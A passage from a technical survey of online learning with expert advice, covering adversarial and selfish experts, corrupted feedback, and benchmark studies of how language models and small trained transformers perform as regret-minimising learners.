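When the best expert never changes, Fixed Share is a little worse than Hedge. At the settings in the example, its regret bound against the best single expert is about 40, compared with 18.6 for Hedge with the best η. Most of this difference comes from the higher learning rate, and sharing adds only 3.7. But sharing keeps adding loss for as long as the game lasts. If A had remained perfect and B had kept making a mistake every five rounds, Fixed Share would have kept losing about two rounds in every thousand, while FTL's regret would have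 stayed at ½.

The choice of α therefore depends on how often the learner expects the best expert to change. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that Fixed Share becomes a Bayesian mixture, which is a form of MW, at α = 0, and a mixture with fixed weights at α = 1. Mourtada and Maillard avoid this choice by letting α fall as 1/t. For squared error, sharing then adds at most (ln T)/η to the regret bound if the best expert never changes. An expert with a tiny share of the weight in round t can still catch up in about ln(tN)/η rounds, so the learner takes only slightly longer to recover when an expert turns adversarial late than when it does so early.

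### Copies and coalitions

A person who controls several experts can decide the outcome of a majority vote. If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90.1% of the time. The table shows the effect of adding accounts that always give the wrong answer.

| Accounts added | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 73.0% |
| 4 | 46.3% |
| 6 | 19.6% |
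| 8 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0% |

Four accounts, less than a third of the panel, are enough to make the vote worse than a coin toss.

For Hedge, adding accounts increases only the ln N in the regret bound. Over 1,000 rounds, a million false accounts raise it for the nine experts from 33 to 83, whatever the accounts do, even if they coordinate. If the false accounts are always wrong, they dominate the predictions for about the first 50 rounds, after which the nine honest experts have more total weight.

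The learner can also give new accounts less starting weight. Mourtada and Maillard let experts join during the game, and in one version all those who join in round t have a combined starting weight of 1/t. The bound on regret against an existing expert then doesn't depend on how many others join later. For squared error over 1,000 rounds, the bound for nine original experts is 8.5, even if a million accounts join in round 2. This doesn't help against accounts present from the first round.

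FTL ignores copies of a bad expert, except in ties, but it is vulnerable to accounts that coordinate. Suppose FTL breaks ties in a fixed order, one honest expert is wrong in every hundredth round, and someone who knows the outcomes in advance controls 100 other accounts. After round 100, the honest expert has made one mistake and the accounts have made none. From then on, only the account that FTL is about to follow gives a wrong answer. Each account makes one mistake over the next 100 rounds, and by then the honest expert has made its second. If this continues, FTL is wrong in each of the last 900 of 1,000 rounds, even though no account makes more than 9 mistakes.

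Random tie-breaking reduces this to about 47 mistakes on average, because the attacker no longer knows which account FTL will follow. Hedge makes at most 57 mistakes on average against any attack that leaves the best expert with 9 mistakes.

### One honest expert and one malicious expert

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner with two experts. The honest expert is right with probability μ in every round. The malicious expert knows the outcome in advance and tries to maximize the learner's total loss. The learner uses MW with a constant η and predicts the weighted average of the two experts' answers.

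If the malicious expert must plan all its answers before the game, always lying is close to the best it can do. The learner's average loss then approaches 1 − μ, the same as the honest expert's. This plan would fail badly against a learner that includes opposites, since the opposite of an expert who always lies is always right.

An expert that adapts to its current weight can do more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, analyse a simple strategy of this kind. Suppose that μ = 0.7, each mistake halves an expert's weight, and the two start with equal weights. The malicious expert alternates between two states:

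- **Its share is ½.** It lies. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share falls to ⅓.
- **Its share is ⅓.** It tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which brings its share back to ½.

It therefore lies when it has more influence and regains trust when it has less. In the long run, it has more influence in 30% of rounds, when the learner's expected loss is 0.65, and less in the other 70%, when the expected loss is 0.2. The learner's average loss is 0.335, compared with 0.3 for the honest expert, so regret grows by at least 35 every 1,000 rounds.

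Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.51 here. Hedge's ordinary regret bound gives a tighter upper bound in this case. It limits the long-run average loss to 0.387, which is the honest expert's loss plus η/8 ≈ 0.087.

They conclude that MW can't resist a malicious expert, but this is true only if η stays constant. They also show that with η = √(8 ln 2 / t) in round t, the average loss returns to 1 − μ. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is then at most 37.5 above the honest expert's. This follows from the general worst-case bound for a falling learning rate, so the learner doesn't need to detect the malicious expert.

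### Experts who want influence

Some experts want a high weight but don't want the learner to fail. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, publicly rated the pollsters whose results it combined, and a pollster with a low rating could lose business. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) examines when such experts have a reason to report what they believe.

The answer depends on the loss function. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of rain is b and reports p. Under absolute error, it expects a loss of

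b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

If b is below ½, this expected loss is lowest at p = 0, so an expert who believes the chance of rain is 49% should report 0%. If another expert is certain of rain and reports 100%, the average of their reports is 50%, although the average of their beliefs is 74.5%. Under squared error, the expected loss is lowest at p = b, so the expert should report b. Losses that reward honest reports in this way are called proper.

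Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honest reporting maximises an expert's expected weight exactly when the factor that multiplies its weight is a proper scoring rule. These rules also make honest reporting optimal for groups that collude to maximise their combined weight, because the expected total is highest when each member maximises its own expected weight.

If the learner cares about absolute error and the experts are selfish, deterministic weighted majority loses, in the worst case, about four times as much as the best expert's honest forecasts would have, compared with twice as much when the experts are honest. A proper update rule lowers the factor to 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41, and a randomised version lowers it to 2.62. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that, under mild conditions, no rule achieves sublinear regret in this setting. The ordinary regret bound still holds, but it compares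 the learner with the experts' reports, which may be much worse than their beliefs.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) argues that experts care about their share of the total weight, not the weight itself. An expert can then gain by misreporting its belief, even under squared error. Suppose three experts have equal weights, the first believes the chance of rain is 50%, and the other two report 0%. If it rains, the others lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by reporting a slightly higher chance of rain than it believes. With an update factor of 1 − η × loss and η = 0.5, its best report is about 53%, which raises its expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

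Their solution, Weighted-Score Update, multiplies each expert's share by

1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss).

The shares always add up to 1 without rescaling, so an expert maximises its expected share in the next round by minimising its own expected loss. The regret is at most 2√(T ln N), which is 2.8 times Hedge's bound. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class, all rules that reward honesty work like betting pools, in which experts stake part of their share and the losers' stakes go to the winners.

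Freeman and colleagues tested their rule on forecasts of American football games from two seasons of a public contest, with 267 games in each. Its regret was almost the same as that of MW with the factor 1 − η × loss, while Hedge did better than both. All the rules received the same forecasts, so the test shows that rewarding honesty adds little regret, but it doesn't measure how much worse MW would do if forecasters manipulated it.

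Weighted-Score Update rewards honesty only if experts care about the next round alone. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule with sublinear regret that also rewards honesty from experts who plan ahead. Before each choice, the learner picks one expert at random for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that round. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points, which makes the rule a form of Follow the Perturbed Leader. If an expert believes the rounds are independent, it can improve its chances of being followed in any future round only by lowering its own expected loss.

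The regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor, compared with √(T ln N) for Hedge. For 100 experts, √N is 10 and √(ln N) is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any rule truthful in this sense must have regret of at least order √(TN), but have not proved it.

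## When the feedback on who was right is corrupted

When a malicious expert gives bad advice, correct scores soon reveal it. The learner loses this protection if someone tampers with the scores. FTL and MW rely only on the experts' recorded losses, so false scores can shift them from a good expert to a bad one.

Majority vote does not use the experts' recorded scores, so its accuracy stays the same even if every score is false.

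### A small attack on Follow-the-Leader

Suppose expert A is always right and expert B is always wrong. In the first three rounds, someone swaps their scores. After that, all the scores are correct.

| Round | True losses (A, B) | Recorded losses (A, B) | Recorded totals before the round (A, B) | FTL follows | FTL's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | either | ½ (expected) |
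| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 0 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | B | 1 |
| 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | B | 1 |
| 7 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | either | ½ (expected) |
| 8 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | A | 0 |

Three rounds of false feedback cause FTL to make six mistakes, more than half of them after the attack has ended. The learner also can't measure the full damage from the recorded scores, which give FTL 4 losses and A 3, so FTL's regret appears to be 1 when it is really 6.

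No rule that learns from scores can do well if every score may be false, so the guarantees depend on a corruption budget C. Two lines of research define this budget differently and reach very different results.

### A budget shared by all the experts

*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) starts from the stochastic setting with a gap Δ. An attacker sees each round's true losses and may change what the learner observes. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any one expert's loss, and the total over all rounds is at most C. Swapping A's and B's scores adds 1 per round, so C is 3 in the example above. In one application, fake users distort the feedback to a system that recommends content, but its operator cares about how well it serves the real users.

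For MW with η = √(ln N/t) in round t, they prove that the expected regret is at most of order

ln N/Δ + C,

however long the game lasts. The learner needs to know neither Δ nor C. The bound measures regret on the true losses, against the expert with the lowest expected true loss. The first term is the usual cost of finding the best expert when the scores are honest.

With two experts, FTL's expected regret is at most of order 1/Δ + C, even though false scores stay in the totals after the attack ends. For example, suppose the false scores leave the better expert 10 mistakes behind. With a gap of 0.1, that expert needs about 100 honest rounds to catch up, but following its rival adds only 0.1 to the expected regret per round, or about 10 in total. A smaller gap makes the recovery longer but reduces the regret per round in proportion, so the total stays about the same.

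No rule can avoid the C term. Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and the attacker records a loss of zero for both in the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell them apart during those rounds and loses at least C/2 on average.

The constants in the proof are very large. For N = 4 experts, a gap of Δ = 0.2 and C = 10, they give a bound of about 12,400. If the learner knows the gap and sets η = Δ/2, the bound is 4 ln N/Δ + 4C, or about 68.

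In short games, a simpler argument gives a better bound. In each round, the attacker can lower the recorded loss of the expert the learner follows and raise that of the best expert, each by at most the amount of corruption in that round. True regret therefore exceeds recorded regret by at most 2C. Hedge's worst-case bound holds for any recorded losses, so over 1,000 rounds with four experts and C = 10, its true regret is at most 26.3 + 20 = 46.3.

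This also shows how much tampering MW can tolerate before majority vote might be the better choice. In the earlier pool of one 90% expert and two 60% experts, Hedge's expected loss over 1,000 rounds exceeds that of the 90% expert by at most 23.4 + 2C, while the vote's exceeds it by 108. Hedge is therefore guaranteed a lower expected loss than the vote if the attacker falsifies at most 42 rounds.

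### Two ways to lower the learning rate

MW with a falling η, as described earlier, recomputes every weight from the expert's total loss, so all past losses count equally. The alternative is to multiply each old weight by e^(−η × loss), using that round's η. Early losses then count more than late ones, because η was larger when they occurred.

Recomputing the weights and updating the old ones are identical when η is constant. When η falls and the scores are honest, the regret of both methods stops growing in the stochastic setting with a gap, and their bounds differ only by small logarithmic factors. Amir and colleagues found a sharp difference once the scores are corrupt. Their bound of order ln N/Δ + C applies to recomputed weights, whereas updating the old weights can lead to regret of order C/Δ, unless the gap is extremely small.

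In the paper's example, the better of two experts has an expected loss of ½(1 − Δ) per round and the other ½(1 + Δ). In each of the first C rounds, when η is highest, the attacker gives the better expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. With C = 10 and Δ = 0.1, and ignoring chance fluctuations, a learner that recomputes the weights takes about 110 rounds to give the better expert half the weight again. A learner that updates the old weights takes about 800, because η has fallen by the time the honest losses arrive and each one counts for less than the false ones did.

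Their simulations with two experts and gaps from 0.05 to 0.4 showed the same reversal. Updating the old weights gave lower regret when the scores were uncorrupted and much higher regret when they were corrupted.

### Altered predictions or altered scores

Ito (2021) points out in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that whether to judge the learner on true or altered losses depends on what the attacker changes. If the attacker changes only the recorded losses, the true losses are what matter. If the attacker changes the experts' predictions before the learner receives them, the learner acts on the altered predictions and actually suffers the altered losses.

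For altered losses, Ito proves that MW with a falling learning rate has expected regret of order

ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ),

and that no rule can guarantee a lower order. When C is large, this is a big improvement on ln N/Δ + C. It is also where MW is clearly more robust than FTL. With C = 1,000, an attacker can dictate every loss in the first 1,000 rounds and use the half-point sequence that gives FTL a regret of 499.75. For two experts and a gap of 0.2, the formula above gives about 62 with its constants set to 1.

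Ito's proof that this order is the best possible uses a subtler attack. The attacker shrinks the best expert's advantage without making that expert look bad. In the same example, it reduces the gap from 0.2 to about 0.012 for 5,000 rounds, which is the hardest gap for a game of that length.

### A separate budget for every expert

Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu, in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, give the attacker more freedom. The true losses can be any sequence in which one expert never incurs a loss. Each expert's recorded losses may differ from its true ones by up to C in total. Because the best expert's true loss, L*, is zero, the learner's regret equals its true loss.

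With four experts and C = 10, the attacker can now make 40 full changes to individual scores and spread them over different rounds. It can protect whichever expert the learner is following, then switch to another when that expert's budget runs out.

This makes a loss of order C ln N unavoidable. With four experts and C = 10, the attack has two phases of 10 rounds:

1. Two experts, chosen at random, are wrong in every round. The record shows all four as right.
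2. The record now correctly shows those two as wrong. One of the other two, again chosen at random, is also wrong in every round, but the record shows both as right.

In each phase, the learner can't tell which of the apparently good experts are really wrong, so it loses at least 5 on average per phase, or 10 over the two phases, even though its recorded loss can be close to zero. Each expert needs false scores in only one phase, so no expert exceeds the budget. With N experts, where N is a power of two, there are log₂ N phases and the learner loses at least ½C log₂ N.

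If the learner knows C, it can come within a constant factor of this limit by following a random expert among those with a recorded loss of at most C. The perfect expert always remains in this group, because all of its recorded losses are false. Papagiannis and colleagues prove that the learner's expected true loss is then at most (2C + 1) ln N + 2C, which is about 49 in the example.

FTL does much worse in large pools. It can follow each imperfect expert through C hidden mistakes and C + 1 recorded ones before the perfect expert takes the lead, so its true loss can reach (N − 1)(2C + 1) if it breaks ties in a fixed order. For C = 10, that is 63 with four experts and almost 21,000 with 1,000 experts, compared with the elimination rule's bound of 165 for 1,000 experts.

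### What multiplicative weights loses

For MW with a constant learning rate, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, prove that the true loss is at most of order

ln N/η + ηC² + C ln N.

Setting the constants to 1 shows how much η matters. For C = 10 and N = 4:

| η | ln N/η | ηC² | C ln N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 100 | 13.9 | about 115 |
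| 0.1 | 13.9 | 10 | 13.9 | about 38 |

A learner that knows C can therefore set η = 1/C and achieve the optimal order, C ln N. These sums leave out the proof's constants and are only for comparison. With the constants included, the guarantees are about 142 and 59.

The proof splits the true loss into the recorded loss and the loss from mistakes missing from the record. The standard MW bound keeps the recorded loss small, but the hidden loss is harder to control. An expert's false scores can add at most C times that expert's peak share of the weight to the learner's loss. If the shares never changed, they would sum to 1 and the total added loss would be at most C. But different experts can hold a large share at different times, so their peak shares can sum to much more than 1.

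Sima and colleagues bound the sum of the experts' peak shares using the total weight, which starts at N. The total never falls below e^(−ηC), because the expert with the lowest recorded loss always keeps at least that much weight. Another expert can take over a large share only if the total has fallen, so the peak shares add up to at most 1 + ln N + ηC. Multiplying by C gives the terms C ln N and ηC².

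Papagiannis and colleagues describe an attack that forces a true loss of order ηC²/ln N when there are at least C experts, so the squared term is not just a weakness of the proof. The attacker first records C false mistakes against the perfect expert. It then promotes one of the others by hiding its mistakes while recording everyone else's. Once this expert has most of the weight, it is wrong round after round, and the attacker keeps hiding its mistakes. When the budget for hiding them runs out, the attacker promotes another expert. A higher η makes each promotion quicker, so the attacker can fit in more before the perfect expert regains the lead.

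### Why restarting helps when C is unknown

A learner that doesn't know C could try to adjust η over time using the recorded losses. Sima and colleagues prove that this fails for MW when MW updates its old weights. For any exponent β between 1 and 1.5, and any rule for setting η from past scores, there are a pool, a budget C and a sequence of losses for which the true loss is at least of order C^β. This exceeds C ln N when C is large and N grows like a power of C.

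Their attack puts the learner in a dilemma. At first, the record shows one expert after another starting to fail:

- If the learner responds with low rates, it keeps following experts with bad records. The attacker leaves most of these scores true, so the learner loses a lot.
- If it responds with high rates, the experts' weights end up far apart. The attacker then lets the favourites fail in turn, starting with the one that has the most weight, and hides each one's mistakes while the learner still follows it.

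Lowering the learning rate later doesn't undo the differences in weight that earlier high rates created. The proof doesn't cover recomputing all the weights with the current η, the method that withstood corruption better in the stochastic setting.

Restarting removes those differences. The learner begins with a guess of 1 for C and sets η to 1 divided by the guess. The lowest recorded total cannot exceed C, because the perfect expert's recorded losses are all false. When this total reaches twice the guess, the learner adopts it as the new guess, resets every weight to 1 and continues with the lower η. With yes/no losses and C = 10, it uses at most four guesses: 1, 2, 4 and 8. The true loss is at most of order C ln C ln N. Sima and colleagues suspect that a better proof could remove the extra ln C.

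They tested three versions of MW against their attack, with pools of 16 to 4,096 experts and 20,000 rounds. The true loss grew roughly as C^1.07 for a learner that knew C, C^1.03 for one that used restarts, and C^1.44 for one that continuously adjusted its learning rate. Restarts help here because much of what the learner has learned is false, though they are wasteful when one expert is clearly better and the scores are uncorrupted.

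Even if the best expert makes mistakes, MW can still achieve regret of order √(C(C + L*) ln N) + C ln N, provided that C is at least 1 and the learner knows C and L*. For four experts, C = 10 and L* = 100, this expression is about 53 with the constants set to 1.

### Random scoring errors

Accidental scoring errors do less harm, because they usually don't favour any particular expert. Suppose the learner records the wrong outcome in a random 20% of rounds. An expert who is wrong 30% of the time then appears wrong 38% of the time, and one who is wrong 40% of the time appears wrong 44% of the time. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, so the learner needs a record almost three times as long to be equally sure of the ranking. *Prediction with expert advice under additive noise* (Bhatt and Kostina, 2025) derives regret bounds for scores with several kinds of random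 noise, including normally distributed noise.

Papagiannis and colleagues also use their model to handle random errors whose frequency is unknown and may change from round to round. If one expert is perfect and each recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most γ < ½, their method's expected number of true mistakes is at most of order (ln N)²/(1 − 2γ)⁴, however long the game lasts. The learner doesn't need to know γ. The method scores experts by comparing them in pairs, since even a perfect expert would eventually accumulate many recorded mistakes.

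## The three rules as baselines for language models

A language model can play the same game as FTL and MW, but nobody has proved a regret bound for one, so judging it means running it on many sequences alongside rules whose strengths and weaknesses are clear. Anand and colleagues did this with two language models and with small transformers they trained for the task, using only correct feedback.

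### Four experts in three regimes

Each sequence has four experts and 100 yes/no rounds. The outcomes are fair coin flips, and each expert is right with a fixed probability, independently of the others and of earlier rounds. These probabilities come at random from ranges that define three regimes, with 30 sequences in each:

| Regime | How often the four experts are right |
|---|---|
| Stratified | 90–100%, 65–80%, 55–70%, 45–60% |
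| Flat | 60–70%, and three at 40–60% |
| Anti-signal | 60–70%, 0–10%, and two at 40–60% |

In the stratified regime, one expert dominates. The flat regime is harder than it looks, because the gap between its top two experts is close to 0.12, the hardest gap for four experts over 100 rounds. Its best expert is right 65% of the time on average and the best of the other three about 55%, a gap of 0.1. The anti-signal regime is a randomised version of the earlier pool in which one expert was right only 5% of the time.

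Anand and colleagues compared MW and majority vote with a Bayesian learner that estimates each expert's accuracy. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each round, its estimate for an expert is

(times right + 1) / (rounds + 2).

It then takes a weighted vote, with the log-odds weights from the majority vote section computed from these estimates instead of the true accuracies.

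| Regime | Middle of the best expert's range | MW | Majority vote | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 95% | 93.6% | 81.1% | 93.5% |
| Flat | 65% | 61.8% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| Anti-signal | 65% | 60.2% | 38.0% | 93.5% |

MW and the Bayesian learner are practically tied in the first two regimes. In the stratified regime, the best expert's log-odds weight usually exceeds the other three experts' weights combined, so even a learner given the experts' accuracies could do little better than copy the best expert. Both learners come within about 1.5 mistakes of that expert over 100 rounds.

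The Bayesian learner and MW differ in the anti-signal regime because only the Bayesian learner can count an expert's vote for the opposite side. Suppose that after ten rounds the bad expert has been right once and the best expert seven times. The Bayesian learner estimates their accuracies at 1/6 and 2/3, which gives them weights of −1.61 and 0.69. If both say yes and the other two experts have zero weight, it predicts no. MW used η = √(ln N/T) ≈ 0.12 here, so the bad expert still has about half the best expert's weight, and MW counts it for the side the bad expert chose.

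The comparison in this row somewhat favors the Bayesian learner because the experts have fixed accuracies and independent errors, which match its assumptions exactly. If several experts made the same mistakes, the learner would count the same evidence several times. If the bad expert suddenly improved, the learner would keep reversing good advice for a long time. MW could also exploit the bad expert if the pool included every expert's opposite.

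### DeepSeek-V3 with and without a note

The main language model in the study was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. It was told that some experts might be consistently more accurate and that it should use past outcomes to identify them, but the instructions did not name a rule. The instructions had two wordings, one with abstract predictions of 0 or 1 and one with weather forecasters predicting sun or rain.

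In one version of the test, the model had only the conversation so far. In the other, it also wrote a short note after every outcome and was given that note in the next round. The table shows the model's average regret after 100 rounds, with the standard deviation across the 30 sequences.

| Regime | Weather, no note | Weather, note | Abstract, no note | Abstract, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 12.7 ± 5.9 | 7.7 ± 7.0 | 13.9 ± 8.2 | 7.6 ± 7.0 |
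| Flat | 8.5 ± 5.0 | 8.7 ± 7.1 | 8.2 ± 5.1 | 6.0 ± 5.4 |
| Anti-signal | 21.9 ± 7.0 | 12.5 ± 7.7 | 17.5 ± 7.6 | 5.0 ± 10.2 |

The accuracies in the previous table imply a regret of roughly 14 for majority vote and 1.5 for MW in the stratified regime. Without a note, DeepSeek-V3 therefore did about as well as majority vote, which learns nothing, although every past prediction and outcome was in its context. Anand and colleagues suspect that it relied on the last few rounds, because its regret was also close to that of a rule that takes a vote among the experts who were right in the previous round.

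With a note, the model's regret fell by almost half. In the weather wording, 21 of the 30 final notes in this regime were running tallies such as "A:45/100, B:94/100, C:69/100, D:77/100", a format nobody had suggested. FTL and MW need only a correct tally. By the formula in the section on clearly better experts, FTL's expected regret for typical stratified experts is below 2. The model's regret of 7.7 was still much higher, perhaps partly because eight of the other nine final notes recorded only the latest round.

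With the abstract wording, most of the final notes were lists of individual rounds, and the conversation grew to more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Average regret was almost the same as with the weather wording.

The note helped most in the anti-signal regime, where a coin toss has a regret of about 15 and majority vote about 27. Without a note, the model did worse than a coin toss. With a note and the abstract wording, it roughly matched MW. It can't have consistently predicted the opposite of the bad expert, since that would have brought its regret down to about −28, and none of its notes described doing so. It may have done so some of the time. When the researchers deleted the conversation and left only the note, the model's regret rose from 5.0 to 11.3, which suggests that it had been using something in the history that it never wrote down.

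The standard deviations are often as large as the effect of the note, so on any single sequence the note could easily make no difference or do harm. The averages over 30 sequences are more reliable, with standard errors between 0.9 and 1.9 mistakes. The improvements in the stratified and anti-signal regimes are three to five times the standard error of the difference, too large to attribute to chance, but the improvement of 2.2 in the flat regime could well be chance.

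### Why notes did not help Qwen-3-14B

Qwen-3-14B, a model with 14.8 billion parameters, has a context limit of 40,960 tokens, which the conversation and notes together would have filled after 42 to 50 rounds. Anand and colleagues therefore made the note the model's only memory and compared this with a version that had the full conversation but no note. This comparison tests whether a note can replace the conversation history, which is a harder test than whether adding a note to the history helps.

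| Regime and wording | DeepSeek-V3, history only | DeepSeek-V3, note only | Qwen-3-14B, history only | Qwen-3-14B, note only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified, weather | 12.7 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 32.0 |
| Stratified, abstract | 13.9 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Flat, weather | 8.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 12.0 |
| Flat, abstract | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Anti-signal, weather | 21.9 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| Anti-signal, abstract | 17.5 | 11.3 | 16.5 | 20.3 |

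DeepSeek-V3 did better with the note alone in all six comparisons, while Qwen-3-14B did worse in five and about the same in the sixth. Qwen's notes recorded only who had been right in the latest round, and each new note replaced the one before, so the model never had more than one round of memory. Its regret of 32 is more than twice that of majority vote, which needs no memory.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote different notes when it no longer had the conversation. In the abstract wording, tallies replaced most of its lists of rounds. In the weather wording, about a quarter of its final notes split each expert's record into sunny and rainy days, which made the overall ranking harder to see.

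The study doesn't show why only one of the models kept a tally, because they differ in size and training, and the researchers sampled Qwen's answers with some randomness but took DeepSeek's most likely ones. Both models are now old. They also had to answer without reasoning or tools, and a model that could write out its reasoning or run a few lines of code might have kept count easily.

### A transformer trained for the task

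Anand and colleagues also trained a transformer with only 126,000 parameters to predict the outcomes. The four experts' accuracies were chosen at random between 30% and 90%, and training sequences had at most 200 rounds. The transformer could carry only a single vector of 64 numbers from one round to the next. A second version was identical except that its memory was one token from a fixed vocabulary.

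| Rounds | Vector memory | Token memory | MW | Bayesian learner | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
| 200 | −1.4 | 25.8 | 2.6 | −2.1 | 26.1 |
| 500 | −7.0 | 61.8 | 2.9 | −10.5 | 62.4 |
| 1,000 | −21.1 | 146.1 | 4.9 | −27.9 | 144.1 |

The vector version had lower regret than MW at every horizon, including horizons five times as long as any it had trained on. Its memory held a running total of each expert's losses, which the researchers could recover with a linear formula, although it was never trained to keep one. It also used these totals. When the researchers replaced its memory with one from another sequence, it followed the other sequence's best expert in more than 90% of the rounds where the two sequences' best experts disagreed.

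The model beat multiplicative weights (MW) by combining the totals differently. Like the Bayesian learner, it gained from the votes of several good experts and could partly reverse a bad expert's votes. In the anti-signal regime it was right 81.6% of the time, even though it had never trained with an expert below 30% accuracy. But it did worse than MW when the experts were close in accuracy or made correlated errors.

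The token version ended up as a majority vote. Training failed to find a rule like MW that fits in one token, although such a rule exists. One token holds about 8 bits, and a hand-built version of MW that stores only 8 bits had a regret of 14.6 after 1,000 rounds.

A further experiment tested whether training can also produce a worst-case guarantee. In each sequence, the outcomes matched one hidden expert's predictions, except that each outcome was flipped with probability 20%. The best possible predictor for these sequences is MW with η = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, as in the section on the weights as Bayesian beliefs. Regret is measured in log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the actual outcome.

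One of two training runs reproduced MW almost exactly. Its regret after 500 rounds was 1.51, compared with 1.39 for MW. The other run learned the rule only partially and had a regret of 21.5.

Then an adversary chose each outcome after seeing the transformer's prediction and raised its regret to 47 within 500 rounds. MW's regret can't exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39 on any sequence. MW gives a whole sequence of outcomes the average of the probabilities that the four experts give it, which is at least a quarter of the best expert's probability. Taking logarithms gives the bound. The transformer had learned to imitate MW only on the kind of data it trained on, so matching MW's regret on random sequences is no evidence that a model shares MW's guarantee.

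### Other tests of regret and trust

In an earlier study, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 full information about the losses. Its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most of their tests, but they found simple sequences on which it did not.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* reports a smaller test with bandit feedback, where the model saw the result of only the option it chose. There were five options and 100 rounds, and the best option paid off 20 percentage points more often than the others. In 20% of runs, the newer GPT-4o never chose the best option in the second half of the game. This stopped happening once the researchers converted the feedback into an estimate of every option's loss.

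Models can also state the right rule without following it, much as DeepSeek-V3 kept good tallies but did not fully use them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave a correct rationale 87% of the time in a bandit task. In 58% of those cases, it still picked the option with the best rewards so far. Further training on the task's rewards lowered the regret of two smaller Gemma models.

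More recent models do much better, at least when the prompt gives all the probabilities. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios. In each scenario, a model decides three times whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. Regret here is the extra expected cost of a decision compared with the best option, as a percentage of the difference in expected cost between the best and worst options.

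| Model | Best decision chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 2.96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 6.68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 5.19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 7.99% |

In July 2026, *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* still described regret minimisation as unsolved for current language models. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is hard to reconcile with that as a general claim, although these scenarios are much shorter than 100 rounds of expert advice.

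Failure to notice evidence was not the main cause of the weaker models' mistakes. In one set of 32 scenarios where checking the partner cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29. Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities a Bayesian learner would have calculated. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, so accurate probabilities alone did not reliably produce better decisions.

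Trust in other models is harder to measure, because a model can read the advisers' arguments as well as their records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five rounds of history in which one adviser was always right and another always wrong. The advisers kept these roles for the final question in one test and swapped them in a second. FTL would always be right in the first test and always wrong in the second. A trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could also read the advisers' reasoning, solved 86.5% of maths problems in the first test and 81.1% in the second, so it had hardly used the history.

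Ignoring the record did no harm there because the arguments were informative. When both advisers gave wrong answers, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7%. Zhou and colleagues got untrained models to use the history by having them summarise it before seeing the new question. For the Qwen model, this raised accuracy on a coding benchmark from 50.0% to 75.7% when the advisers gave only their answers.

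The records can also be kept outside the model. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) added a Bayesian estimate of each adviser's reliability to Qwen3-14B, the model whose own notes had failed in the expert-prediction task. The estimate depends on the type of question and also covers the model's unaided answers, so the model can ignore all six advisers when they are estimated to be less reliable than it is. The table shows the model's accuracy on the harder of two groups of benchmarks as the researchers replaced more of the advice with plausible wrong answers.

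| Share of advice replaced | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Advice without reliability estimates | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
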